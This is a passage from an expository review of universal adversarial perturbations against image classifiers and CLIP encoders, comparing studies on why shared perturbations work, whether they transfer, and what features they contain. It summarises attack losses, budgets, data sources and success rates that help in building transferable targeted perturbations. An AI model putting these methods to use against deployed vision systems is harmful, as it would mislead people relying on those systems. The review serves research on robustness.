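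They proved that this direction is the best choice under a simplified model of the loss. The model allows a different multiple of δ for each signal, including negative multiples. This gives the attacker more freedom than a real universal perturbation, which has the same length and sign for every signal.

A second theorem bears on why so few inputs can suffice. Suppose that no gradient is longer than L, and let Δ be the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of the matrix. With probability 1 − η, the sine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one is at most

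(4√2 L²/Δ) · √(ln(4n/η)/N),

where n is the number of values in each input. The dimension n enters only through a logarithm, so what matters is whether one direction clearly stands out. As a guarantee the bound is weak. For inputs the size of an ImageNet picture and η = 0.05, even the most favourable gap requires about 2,100 samples to ensure an angle below 30°, so it cannot account for the success that Khrulkov and Oseledets had with 16 images.

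Lei and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation on ECCT, another transformer, for a longer code, and tried it on other decoders. It raised CrossMPT's failure rate from 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 880. The failure rate of min-sum, a classical decoder, rose only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,700, so min-sum was more reliable than CrossMPT under attack. All three decoders had the same code and channel, so the direction that the two transformers share must come from what they learned or from their design.

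## The case that sharing makes perturbations weaker and more recognisable

Geometry can explain how one vector crosses many decision boundaries, but not what the vector contains. Park and colleagues treat universality as a constraint on the attacker and compare perturbations made with and without it. A universal perturbation made to push images towards the class "bird" contains shapes that people recognise as birds. Compared with perturbations made without the constraint, it also contains much less of the information that a new network could use to classify ordinary photographs.

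Most of the experiments use ImageNet-M10, a subset of ImageNet with ten broad classes such as dog, bird, truck and fungus, each made up of six original classes. The network is ResNet-18, a small ResNet. Every attack is targeted and has an ℓ2 budget of 6.0, unless stated otherwise. PGD computes both kinds of perturbation, so sharing should be the only difference between them.

Park and colleagues also optimised each per-image perturbation for ten steps and each universal one for up to 100 passes over the base set. They found that the exact settings for universal perturbations hardly mattered once there were enough passes, but they describe no such check for the per-image ones. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work reporting that targeted attacks converge slowly, and they ran theirs for 200 steps. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the longer optimisation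 of the universal perturbations.

### Shapes that people recognise

When Park and colleagues magnified the universal perturbations, they found dog and cat heads, birds, an insect, mushrooms and the outlines of cars and trucks. The magnified per-image perturbations looked like noise whatever the target.

Park and colleagues tested whether visible features such as a bird head affect the network's answer. From a universal perturbation, they cut 64 random pieces of 80 × 80 pixels, each about an eighth of the picture. They added each piece alone to test images and measured its targeted success rate. In ℓ2 perturbations some pieces are much stronger than others, so they first scaled all pieces up to the ℓ2 norm of the strongest. The pieces that looked most like the target class had the highest success rates.

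Park and colleagues judged the likeness by eye and report no test with outside viewers. The unrecognisable parts also contribute to the attack's success. Under an ℓ∞ budget, which allows every region to be changed by the full amount, they blanked out the least successful pieces or replaced them with copies of the best one. Both changes lowered the success of the whole perturbation.

In a second experiment, Park and colleagues shifted the perturbations horizontally and vertically, wrapping whatever left one edge of the picture around to the opposite edge. The success rate of per-image perturbations towards "bird", each tested on its own image, fell to the 10% expected by chance once the shift exceeded eight pixels. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect at much larger shifts. People also recognise a bird wherever it is in the picture, so they count this as a second way universal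 perturbations are closer to human vision.

The shifts also matter when judging how varied universal perturbations are. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called theirs diverse because any two were almost at right angles, but Park and colleagues doubt that the angle is the right measure of diversity. They computed several perturbations towards "feline" from different starting points, and these looked alike. A penalty designed to make them differ mostly rearranged the same patterns. A detailed pattern can be nearly at right angles to a copy of itself shifted by a few pixels, so two perturbations at nearly right angles may still have much the same content. The 2016 perturbations from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had no chosen target, however, which leaves more room for real variety.

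Two papers from 2017 had already reported recognisable patterns. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) trained a network that turns 100 random numbers into a universal perturbation. When the target was "golf ball", a golf ball's dimples were plainly visible in the perturbation. These perturbations, with an ℓ∞ size of 10, succeeded on 51% to 73% of ImageNet pictures, depending on the network attacked. In one of the examples they selected, VGG-19 went from 99.9% confidence in "Indian cobra" to 99.7% in "golf ball". So a universal, recognisable perturbation can still cause errors as confident as the guacamole one.

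In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) attacked networks that label every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road, building or person. They chose the correct labelling of one scene as the target and computed a single perturbation to make the network give that labelling for any picture. They used 2,975 photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of German and similar street scenes, and an ℓ∞ budget of 10. On new photographs, 91.0% of pixels received the target's label, although a person would still clearly see the original scene.

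The layout of the target scene is easy to see in the perturbation. Buildings and fences, for example, appear as mostly horizontal and vertical edges. When Metzen and colleagues gave the network the perturbation alone, its output strongly resembled the target labelling. They suggest that the attack exploits the networks' tolerance of changes in contrast. This tolerance is normally desirable because it helps a network recognise objects such as buildings in fog, but it also makes the network respond to very faint outlines of those objects.

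Metzen and colleagues also measured how much less effective an attack is when many photographs share one perturbation. In a second attack, they tried to remove pedestrians from the labelling and leave the rest unchanged. The universal perturbation hid 92% of pedestrian pixels in new photographs and preserved 86% of the background. Perturbations made separately for each photograph achieved both aims almost perfectly. On the training photographs, the universal perturbation hid every pedestrian pixel but preserved only 87% of the background. Overfitting therefore explains why it missed some pedestrian pixels in new photographs, but explains little of the damage to the background.

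### What a new network can learn from them

Recognisable shapes seem likely to help identify a picture's class. Park and colleagues thought one might expect universal perturbations to teach a new network more than per-image ones do. They tested this with Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelling experiment, in which a network trains on pictures whose new labels match only the perturbations.

A universal perturbation fails on some images, so Park and colleagues kept only the pictures on which it succeeded and reduced the per-image dataset to the same size. The table shows accuracy on unmodified photographs, where random guessing would score 10%.

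| Pictures and budget | Trained on per-image perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, ℓ2 6.0 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 1.0 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

The universal figures are so low that Park and colleagues compared them with the result for a ResNet-18 with random, fixed features, which still gets more than 30%. They therefore had to check whether the universal perturbations contain any non-robust features, or whether the new networks had only picked up slight shifts in robust ones.

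They ran two checks with the ℓ∞ perturbations. The first assigned the new labels by a fixed rule, as Ilyas and colleagues had done to rule out robust features. Accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, still above chance. The second fitted only a final layer to the universal dataset, using features from previously trained networks. Accuracy was 36.9% with features from an ordinary network and 22.3% with features from an adversarially trained one. Robust features thus account for part of the result, and the non-robust signal is real but small.

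Requiring each perturbation to work on a narrower range of images hardly helped. Accuracy was 23.9% when each base set came from one broad class, such as dogs, and 27.1% when it came from one original ImageNet class, such as a breed of terrier. As Park and colleagues increased the number of images in the base set, the perturbations became easier to recognise and less useful for training, though these two changes began at different base set sizes.

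The low accuracy may instead come from a shortcut in the training data. If every picture labelled "bird" has nearly the same faint bird head in nearly the same place, a network can get the training labels right by detecting that one pattern, without learning anything about birds in general. Per-image perturbations vary from picture to picture, so they don't offer this shortcut. Park and colleagues considered a related concern and found that using more universal perturbations, or more varied ones, raised accuracy only slightly. But most of their attempts to increase variety had little visible effect, so the experiment may still understate what a universal perturbation contains.

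### Bird heads that a robust network ignores

The low scores would be less puzzling if the bird heads were faint traces of robust features, because the training experiment is meant to detect non-robust ones. To test this possibility, Park and colleagues multiplied a universal perturbation towards "bird" by increasing factors and added it to pictures. A robust feature that is too weak to matter at first should affect an adversarially trained network once it is amplified enough.

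On ordinary networks, the attack succeeded more often as the perturbation got stronger, including on a second network that was not used to compute it. The adversarially trained network did not respond to the perturbation at any strength tested, or to isolated pieces of it, even those that looked most like a bird. At every strength, the ordinary network responded more to the pieces that looked more like a bird.

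Park and colleagues also checked whether amplification could work on the adversarially trained network. They computed a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 30 on that network itself, and the network responded to scaled versions of it. The perturbation also fooled the ordinary network, even when they scaled it down.

They conclude that a faint bird head is probably a non-robust feature that people can recognise. Researchers usually describe non-robust features as patterns that mean nothing to people, but that description looks wrong for universal perturbations. Park and colleagues suggest that networks may be fragile partly because they rely on cues that make sense to people but are small in magnitude.

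The inference depends on amplification being a fair test. Multiplying every pixel of a faint bird head by ten does not add missing colours or outlines that an adversarially trained network may need to recognise a bird. Park and colleagues call the method a proxy, because no tool can separate the robust and non-robust parts of a picture. Still, the perturbation computed on the adversarially trained network shows that scaling can affect such a network if the pattern is suitable.

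### Whether they transfer

According to Ilyas and colleagues, two networks trained on the same data learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that uses those features transfers from one to the other. Park and colleagues therefore used transfer as another measure of how much universal perturbations rely on such features. They computed universal and per-image perturbations on one ResNet-18 and tested them on a ResNet-18 with different starting weights and on a VGG-16. The per-image perturbations produced the target label more often on both networks and for all ten target classes.

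This seems to partly contradict Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who called their perturbations "doubly-universal" because they work across networks as well as images. But their 2016 tests did not include per-image perturbations, so they cannot show which kind transfers better. The two papers' scores also differ, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported fooling rates and Park and colleagues reported targeted success rates.

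Metzen and colleagues showed how much this matters by scoring one perturbation as both an untargeted and a targeted attack. They computed it on one segmentation network and tested it on another, PSPNet. Their score is the overlap between two labellings, which is the area where they agree divided by the area that either covers, averaged over classes. The perturbation transferred very well as an untargeted attack, cutting the overlap between PSPNet's output and the correct labelling from 75.8% to 8.8%. It failed as a targeted attack, since the output's overlap with the attacker's target was only 9.5%.

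The untargeted results of Hayes and Danezis on CIFAR-10 fit this. A universal perturbation computed on VGG-19 caused errors on 66.6% of images when tested on that network, 61.2% on ResNet-101 and 55.0% on DenseNet. Any large enough disturbance can cause an error, whereas a targeted attack must produce a pattern that the second network also associates with the target.

Some of the remaining difference comes from which pictures each study counted. The 2016 fooling rates cover all pictures, including those on which the perturbation failed to fool the original network. Park and colleagues counted only pictures that the perturbation had made the original network misclassify, and left out those that already belonged to the target class. The 2016 figures can be converted to this measure only roughly. The VGG-19 perturbation fooled VGG-19 on 77.8% of pictures and GoogLeNet on 53.6%, so between 40%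 and 69% of the pictures that fooled VGG-19 must also have fooled GoogLeNet.

Park and colleagues' normalisation does not explain why universal perturbations transferred less than per-image ones, however. It leaves out the pictures on which a perturbation failed against the original network. Per-image perturbations fool that network on practically every picture and universal ones do not, so leaving out the failures helps the universal ones.

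The choice of per-image attack and classes may matter more. Park and colleagues used ten classes, and one of their two test networks had the same architecture as the original. Targeted per-image attacks transfer well in such conditions. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) reports targeted transfer of 82.5% for ℓ2 PGD and 52.1% for ℓ∞ PGD between ResNet-18s with different starting weights on CIFAR-10.

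Transfer is far worse between different architectures on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) describes the targeted transfer of such attacks as very poor. Zeng and colleagues measured average transfer rates of 21.1% for cross-entropy attacks computed on ResNet-50 and 0.2% for those computed on VGG-16, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16. Universal perturbations could hardly do worse than 0.2%, so Park and colleagues' ranking may not hold in this setting.

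There is also direct evidence that some sharing helps targeted attacks transfer. In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) computed a perturbation for each of many pictures, added it to all the others, and counted how many were then classified as the target. They compared a plain iterative attack with one that randomly resizes the picture at each step, smooths the gradients and averages them over steps. Perturbations from the second attack, which was already known to transfer better, worked on more of the other pictures. Wei and colleagues based a new attack on this pattern, though two attacks are weak evidence for a general rule.

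The self-universality attack requires one perturbation to work both on a whole picture and on randomly cropped, enlarged pieces of it. The perturbation is shared among parts of one picture, so the attack needs no others. In tests by Zeng and colleagues on ResNet-50, it transferred 42.2% of the time on average, compared with 38.6% for Logit, a widely used targeted attack. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) applies the same idea with stronger transformations of the picture.

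Zeng and colleagues noticed that two networks often rely on different parts of a picture to recognise the target class, so target features that fool one network may be in a region that has little effect on the other. Their attack divides the picture into 16 blocks, picks nine at random, and uses a single perturbation to push each of those blocks and the whole picture towards the target class. This raised the average transfer rate of the cross-entropy attack from 21.1% to 36.8% on ResNet-50 and from 0.2% to 10.2% on VGG-16.

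These results can be reconciled with those of Park and colleagues. A perturbation that must work on many crops of one picture can still use that picture's content, and the crops remove patterns specific to one network. A perturbation that must work on thousands of unrelated pictures cannot use anything specific to one picture, and much of what it loses may be what other networks also respond to. If so, a little sharing improves transfer and a lot of it reduces transfer. This is only a plausible reading, because no experiment here follows one attack over the whole range of sharing.

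Transfer and usefulness for training do appear to be related. Nakkiran built per-image attacks that push one network towards the target while keeping ten others on the correct label. Under the ℓ2 budget, they succeeded 99.3% of the time on the first network but only 1.7% of the time on a newly trained one. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with a fixed rule for the new labels. Networks trained on these perturbations got 2.8% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 33.2% for networks trained on standard PGD perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this strengthened the link between transfer and features that a network can learn from.

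The low transfer and low training accuracy of universal perturbations therefore probably come from the same weakness. Nakkiran's attacks show that a perturbation made for a single image can also have this weakness, so poor transfer alone does not show that a perturbation is shared across many images.

### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have repeated Park and colleagues' comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is by Huang and colleagues, whose perturbations must work on many CLIP encoders as well as many pictures. They also made targeted versions, each aimed at a sentence the attacker chose. To score these, they added the sentence to the list of possible labels and counted how often an encoder ranked it first.

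With 64 encoders in the pool, the targeted perturbations had a success rate on encoders outside the pool of 57.2% on ImageNet and 80.4% on average over eight datasets. With 16 encoders, the rates were 50.1% and 75.8%. Targeted universal perturbations can therefore transfer well if the attacker computes them on many networks. Sharing a perturbation across pictures does not by itself favour patterns that other networks also use.

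Huang and colleagues were surprised that their untargeted perturbations looked like buildings mixed with scraps of meaningless text, since earlier untargeted ones generally had no recognisable content. As the pool of encoders grew, the patterns became clearer and the attack more successful. This extends Park and colleagues' finding from perturbations shared among pictures to perturbations shared among networks.

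However, the encoders match these patterns to unrelated things such as cheese, not to buildings. What people recognise in a perturbation can thus differ from what causes the error, so "closer to human vision" is too strong a description for the CLIP patterns. In Park and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the pieces that looked most like a bird were also the best at producing the label "bird". The results may differ because a targeted attack has to supply evidence for the chosen class, which people may well recognise, while an untargeted attack on CLIP only has to move a picture's embedding away from where it was.

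The CLIP patterns also reflect the encoder's training data. Encoders trained on aerial and satellite pictures gave perturbations that looked like such pictures, while changing the photographs used to compute the attack made little difference. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, a recent attack on convolutional networks, draws its training samples from the unfinished perturbation, assuming that it already contains meaningful patterns. This works better than starting from random noise alone.

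Huang and colleagues also describe the older literature differently from Park and colleagues, saying that targeted perturbations often contain features of the target class whether they are universal or made for one image. Park and colleagues saw such features only in universal perturbations. They used the same targets for both kinds, so the choice of target cannot explain the difference. However, they ran their per-image attacks for only ten steps, and longer or differently regularised attacks might produce perturbations that look less like noise.

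## The case that a universal perturbation overrides the image

Park and colleagues compared universal perturbations with per-image ones but paid less attention to the photographs being perturbed. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) had already examined how much of a network's output comes from the photograph and how much from the perturbation. They concluded that a universal perturbation is a strong feature and that the photograph acts as noise. In a per-image attack, however, the photograph still accounts for most of the output.

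### Correlating the output scores

A network computes one raw score per label, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Most analyses look only at the highest score. Zhang and colleagues treat all 1,000 ImageNet scores as a vector and proceed as follows:

1. Give the network the photograph a alone and record its scores, L_a.
2. Give it the perturbation b alone and record L_b.
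3. Give it the sum, c = a + b, and record L_c.
4. Compute how strongly L_c correlates with L_a and with L_b.

They use the Pearson correlation, r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y), the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 if the lists rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Here is an example with four labels and invented scores:

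| | Lorikeet | Macaw | Sea lion | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph alone, L_a | 6 | 1 | −3 | −4 |
| Universal perturbation alone, L_b | −1 | −2 | 7 | −4 |
| Sum, L_c | 1 | −2 | 5 | −4 |

Each row averages zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the product of the sums of squares. The correlation with the photograph is 5/√(62 × 46) = 0.09, and the correlation with the perturbation is 54/√(70 × 46) = 0.95. If a per-image perturbation instead produced the scores 3, 4, −3 and −4, the label would change from lorikeet to macaw, but the correlation with the photograph would still be 47/√(62 × 50) = 0.84. The measure therefore distinguishes an attack that replaces the scores from one that only changes which of two labels scores higher.

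To check the method, Zhang and colleagues added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and gave the sums to VGG-19. In 445 pairs, the sum got the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of these, that photograph was also the one with the higher correlation.

The paper's supplementary material gives results for one photograph on each of three networks. Each cell below shows the correlation with the photograph, then the correlation with the noise or perturbation.

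| Added to the photograph | VGG-19, lorikeet | ResNet-152, space shuttle | AlexNet, water tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97, 0.21 | 0.97, 0.24 | 0.92, 0.56 |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06, 0.95 | −0.12, 0.91 | 0.10, 0.89 |
| Universal, untargeted | 0.14, 0.84 | −0.04, 0.76 | 0.25, 0.62 |
| Per-image, targeted | 0.62, 0.25 | 0.69, 0.17 | 0.42, 0.37 |
| Per-image, untargeted | 0.95, −0.01 | 0.94, −0.11 | 0.98, 0.06 |

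With a targeted universal perturbation, the photograph has almost no effect on the scores. An untargeted per-image perturbation resembles random noise by this measure, but it still changes the label. The lorikeet becomes a macaw, the space shuttle becomes an airliner and the water tower becomes a beacon, all of which are similar to the correct class.

The target's score alone could produce a high correlation only if it were enormous. If the other 999 scores were unrelated, a target score ten standard deviations above them would give a correlation of only about 0.09. Most of the other scores must therefore follow the perturbation too. Moderate correlations are less reliable evidence, since on AlexNet plain noise has a correlation of 0.56 with the sum even though it leaves the label unchanged.

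Three photographs are also a very small sample, but there is broader evidence from a follow-up attack called Jigsaw-UAP. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) reports that the attack's developers averaged the scores of all perturbed training images and found a distribution similar to the scores of the perturbation alone.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a per-image perturbation forms features only in combination with its own photograph. This is compatible with the mislabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks trained on photographs with perturbations added, never on the perturbations alone. It also helps explain why new networks learned very little from universal perturbations in Park and colleagues' work. A pattern can produce a strong response in one network without containing much information about what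 birds or sea lions look like.

The confidence figures are striking. The targeted universal perturbations produced their chosen labels with 99.99% to 100% confidence, and the targeted per-image ones with only 7% to 12%. However, the guacamole example shows that per-image attacks can reach 99%, so these were probably weak ones. The universal attack also favours high confidence by design. For a target t, it minimises

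max(max_{i≠t} C_i(x + v) − C_t(x + v), −κ),

where C_i is the score for label i, v is the perturbation and κ = 10. The loss on an image keeps falling until the target's score leads every other score by 10. With 1,000 labels, a lead of that size guarantees a confidence of at least 95.7%.

### Perturbations made from unrelated photographs

If the photographs act as noise, an attacker should not need photographs of the classes that the network knows. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three other collections: the object-detection datasets COCO and VOC, and the scene dataset Places365. They ran 1,000 steps on batches of 32 photographs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, and let the gradient act only on the target's score. The table shows targeted success rates on ImageNet test images, averaged over eight target classes.

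| Source images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Using unrelated photographs lowered the attack's success rate by at most about seven points. On three targets for the network Inception-v3, Zhang and colleagues' attack averaged 70.2% with COCO and 73.0% with ImageNet. An earlier attack by Poursaeed and colleagues, which trains a second network on ImageNet to generate perturbations, averaged 66.5% on the same targets.

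By the looser measure of fooling rate, the COCO perturbations beat the 2016 algorithm on VGG-16 (92.2% against 78.3%) and VGG-19 (91.6% against 77.8%), even though the 2016 algorithm used ImageNet data and did not have to aim for a target class. They did slightly worse on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. The more recent *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* reports better transfer to unseen networks than attacks that use the training data.

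The averages include some failures. On VGG-19, with "fig" as the target, the success rate was 74.4% with ImageNet photographs but 24.3% with Places365. The choice of photographs also matters a lot when only a few are used. On VGG-16, ten ImageNet photographs gave a targeted success rate of 66.0%, and ten from Places365 gave 0.7%. With 1,000 photographs, both collections gave about 82%.

Blank images and random noise do not work as substitutes for photographs when optimising a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues optimised one perturbation on blank white images and another on random noise, both aimed at "sea lion" on VGG-19. The perturbation optimised on white images looked much like the successful ones, and the network labelled it a sea lion when given the pattern alone, but on real photographs it succeeded only 0.1% of the time. The perturbation optimised on noise had stripes, and the network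 labelled it a zebra.

Photographs hardly affect the output once the perturbation is finished, but the attacker needs varied, image-like backgrounds to find such a perturbation. The claim that "images behave like noise" is therefore too strong in general. Jigsaw-UAP succeeded with artificial images that are locally smooth and mix coarse and fine patterns, a combination that blank images and random noise lack. *Dominant Patterns* (2021) found that COCO photographs worked better than computer-generated images and attributed the gap to the generated set containing only four classes.

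The resulting patterns also act as features mainly for the network they were computed on. A "sea lion" perturbation computed on VGG-19 produced that label on 44.5% of images on VGG-16, a close relative. Outside the VGG pair, no targeted transfer rate exceeded 1.7%, though fooling rates stayed between 35% and 60%. A workshop version of the paper, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), mostly uses the more cautious phrase "behave like features", which fits these results better.

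### Dominant labels

The first universal perturbations had no target, but they still pushed most images into a few classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from one class to another if the perturbation moved most images of the first class to the second. The graph split into separate clusters, and in each cluster most arrows pointed to a single label. They called these labels dominant and guessed that they occupy large regions of the image space.

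*FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) measured this dominance on six convolutional networks and three vision transformers. Without an attack, any one class accounts for about 0.1% of ImageNet images. With the paper's untargeted perturbation, the most common label accounted for 35% of images on AlexNet, 64% to 79% on the transformers and 93% on VGG-16 and VGG-19. All nine networks also gave their most common label to the perturbation alone, as Zhang and colleagues' account predicts.

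Brain coral was the dominant label for GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, but a good attack does not depend on targeting it. On VGG-16, Ye and colleagues' attack succeeded on 93.7% of images when aimed at brain coral, and on 73% to 84% when aimed at ten randomly chosen labels. Zhang and colleagues' attack varied more on the same ten labels, from 24% to 82%. Even if brain coral occupies an unusually large region, an attacker can reach the other labels nearly as well.

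The original image still affects the outcome in some cases. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) drew a similar graph for VOC photographs and found that labels often changed within a category, such as from cat to dog. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), an attack on VGG-16 changed the labels of 46% of images on average, but the rate was below 20% in 77 classes and above 80% in 37 others.

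Zhang and colleagues describe one photograph, of a pineapple, that a targeted universal perturbation failed to override. VGG-19 still classified the perturbed photograph as a pineapple with 99.93% confidence, and its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with those for the photograph alone and 0.28 with those for the perturbation alone. It also predicted "pineapple" when they added a photograph of a jeep to the pineapple photograph. A universal perturbation seems to compete with the features already in the photograph, and it usually has more influence on the classification.

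### Attacking some classes and sparing others

An attacker might want a universal perturbation whose effect depends on the photograph, for example one that makes a network misread aircraft but nothing else. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, call this a class-discriminative universal perturbation. They first tried optimising on only the classes they wanted to attack, five of the 100 in CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs like CIFAR-10. Accuracy on those five classes fell from 65.2% to 2.0%, but accuracy on the other 95, which were not used in the optimisation, also fell, from 70.4% to 16.8%.

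They then added a second loss that rewards correct answers on the spared classes, and filled half of every batch with images from those classes. Accuracy on the five attacked classes now fell only to 16.4%, which is 14 points higher than without these changes. Accuracy on the spared classes still fell by 17 points, to 53.1%.

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues attacked groups of three related classes on four networks, with a budget of 15 instead of the usual 10. The results varied widely. On ResNet-152, accuracy fell by 78.7 points on aircraft and by 16.1 on all other classes. On VGG-16, an attack on space objects lowered accuracy almost as much in the other classes (18.5 points) as in the chosen ones (20.0). Across all the ImageNet tests, the classes they did not target lost between 13 and 20 points. On CIFAR-100, the task also became harder when the attacked classes were more varied, such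 as two groups of related classes at once.

A perturbation whose effect doesn't depend on the photograph is therefore easier to find, even when the attacker optimises on only five classes. Making the effect depend on the photograph is possible, but the attacker must explicitly optimise for it, and the resulting perturbation works less well.

This suggests that sharing may select for exploits that are just as strong but work regardless of context, rather than for milder ones. The printed patch that makes networks classify a scene as a toaster is one such exploit. The "sea lion" perturbations show this selection. When run on white backgrounds, the attack found a pattern that the network recognised only in isolation, but when run on thousands of photographs, it found one that the network recognised almost anywhere.

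### Why networks have such features

The correlation analysis describes what happens to the scores but does not explain why a network responds so strongly to a faint pattern. Saying that universal perturbations work because they contain dominant features nearly restates that they work. Zhang and colleagues present their account as independent of decision boundaries, and they compute their perturbations without using the boundary's curvature. This does not rule out the geometric explanation, because an attack can exploit curved boundaries or shared boundary normals without measuring them.

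Jetley, Lord and Torr give a better reply in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, which connects the geometry to what the network has learned. They found the most curved directions of each class's boundary using much the same method as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in 2017, then added these directions to images in increasing amounts and measured how the network's class scores changed. On CIFAR-10, for example, adding a mild diamond pattern made the network classify a deer as a frog, and the same pattern had this effect on almost any other image.

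The response to such a direction had nearly the same shape for every image. In the paper's notation, the score for a class is roughly G(s) + H(rest), where s is the amount of the pattern in the image and "rest" is everything else. The rest of the image can raise or lower the total, but it hardly changes what the pattern adds. This would explain the dominant labels, since a direction belongs to a particular class. It would also explain the pineapple, whose own features add a great deal.

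On ImageNet, though, the perturbation seems to suppress the photograph's features as well as outweigh them. If the scores of the lorikeet and the "sea lion" perturbation were unrelated and the network merely added them in some proportion, a correlation of 0.95 with the perturbation would leave about 0.31 for the photograph, but the measured value was 0.06.

Jetley and colleagues next removed parts of the images. In many cases, a network needed relatively few of the most curved directions to classify images about as well as before, and the flattest directions contributed little. DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the 2016 universal attack all concentrated their changes in the directions most useful for classification. When the researchers confined DeepFool to less useful directions, it needed larger changes. Networks are thus sensitive to changes in the most useful directions because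 they use those directions to classify ordinary photographs.

This also makes the weakness hard to remove. Jetley and colleagues discarded fine detail from photographs by shrinking them from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again before giving them to AlexNet. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%, and DeepFool perturbations computed for the original network now fooled it on only 41.7% of images. Multiplying the perturbations by ten brought the rate back to 88.3%, although their norm was still only about 1.5% of the photographs' norm.

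They also suggest why adding and subtracting a pattern often has the same effect. A black bird and a white bird contrast with a blue sky in opposite ways, so a useful bird detector has to work for either sign of contrast. On MNIST, where the contrast never reverses, this symmetry may be absent.

Ye and colleagues propose a different cause, neural collapse. Late in training, a network's last hidden layer gives nearly the same output for all images of a class, so a change that fools the network on one of them is likely to fool it on the rest. Their attack looks for the perturbation that changes this layer's output the most. It reached fooling rates of 91.5% to 98.5% on the six convolutional networks, and using one image per class instead of fifty lowered the fooling rate by less than one point. But neural collapse makes outputs alike only within a class, so it does not explain why the same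 perturbation causes images from hundreds of classes to be classified as brain coral.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, looked for a cause in image frequencies, meaning how quickly brightness and colour vary from place to place. They compared universal attacks with networks that hide one picture inside another, where a decoder recovers the hidden picture from changes people cannot see. They also made a universal perturbation from high frequencies only, which is less visible to people. Universal attacks and image hiding both involve a mismatch between what networks and people respond to, but Jetley and colleagues' experiments give more evidence about why training would produce one.

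## The case that what matters is how many constraints an input has room for

The universal attacks described so far have the same goal for every image, either to change the label or to change it to a particular one, such as "sea lion". In *Multi-attacks*, Stanislav Fort (2023) gave each image its own randomly chosen target label. A single perturbation had to make a network classify the first picture as a tree, the second as a plane, the third as a dinosaur, and so on. It succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160. On this view, pixel space has room for so many unrelated constraints that requiring one perturbation to work on a hundred images does little to limit the attack.

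### One perturbation, 160 labels

The loss differs from that of a targeted universal attack in one respect. Each image xᵢ has its own target tᵢ, and the attacker minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, tᵢ)

over a single δ, where L is the cross-entropy. Fort calls the resulting δ a multi-attack. The program updates δ with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each number separately, and unlike PGD it never pulls δ back inside a budget.

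The network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with its 1,000 labels. The images came from CIFAR-10, enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels. After 200 steps, the network gave every image its assigned label in batches of about 160 or fewer. Larger batches produced more successes in total, but some images failed, probably because the optimiser concentrated on the easy ones. Cross-entropy also keeps falling as confidence rises on images that already have the right label. The true limit may be higher than the 160 this simple method reached in 200 steps.

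A perturbation can also meet several demands on a single photograph. Fort found one that gave a picture of an airplane five chosen labels, one for each time it was added. Two perturbations define a flat slice through pixel space, and Fort found a pair that controlled the labels at 288 points on the slice at once. On a map of the slice, the points labelled "laptop" spelled "AGI" and those labelled "turtle" outlined a tortoise, against a background labelled "daisy".

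### Counting the regions

Fort explains multi-attacks with a toy model. Each image has N regions within reach of a perturbation, and in each region the network confidently gives one of C labels.

1. A perturbation moves an image into some region. If all labels are equally common, the region has the target label with probability 1/C.
2. If the regions around different images are unrelated, all n images reach their targets with probability (1/C)ⁿ.
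3. With N regions to try, the attacker can expect at least one success when N(1/C)ⁿ ≥ 1.
4. Taking logarithms, the largest number of images is n ≈ log N / log C.

For C = 1,000 and n = 160, N is 1,000¹⁶⁰, or 10⁴⁸⁰. Nobody could add that many perturbed copies of an image to a training set, so Fort doubts defences that try to cover the possibilities one by one.

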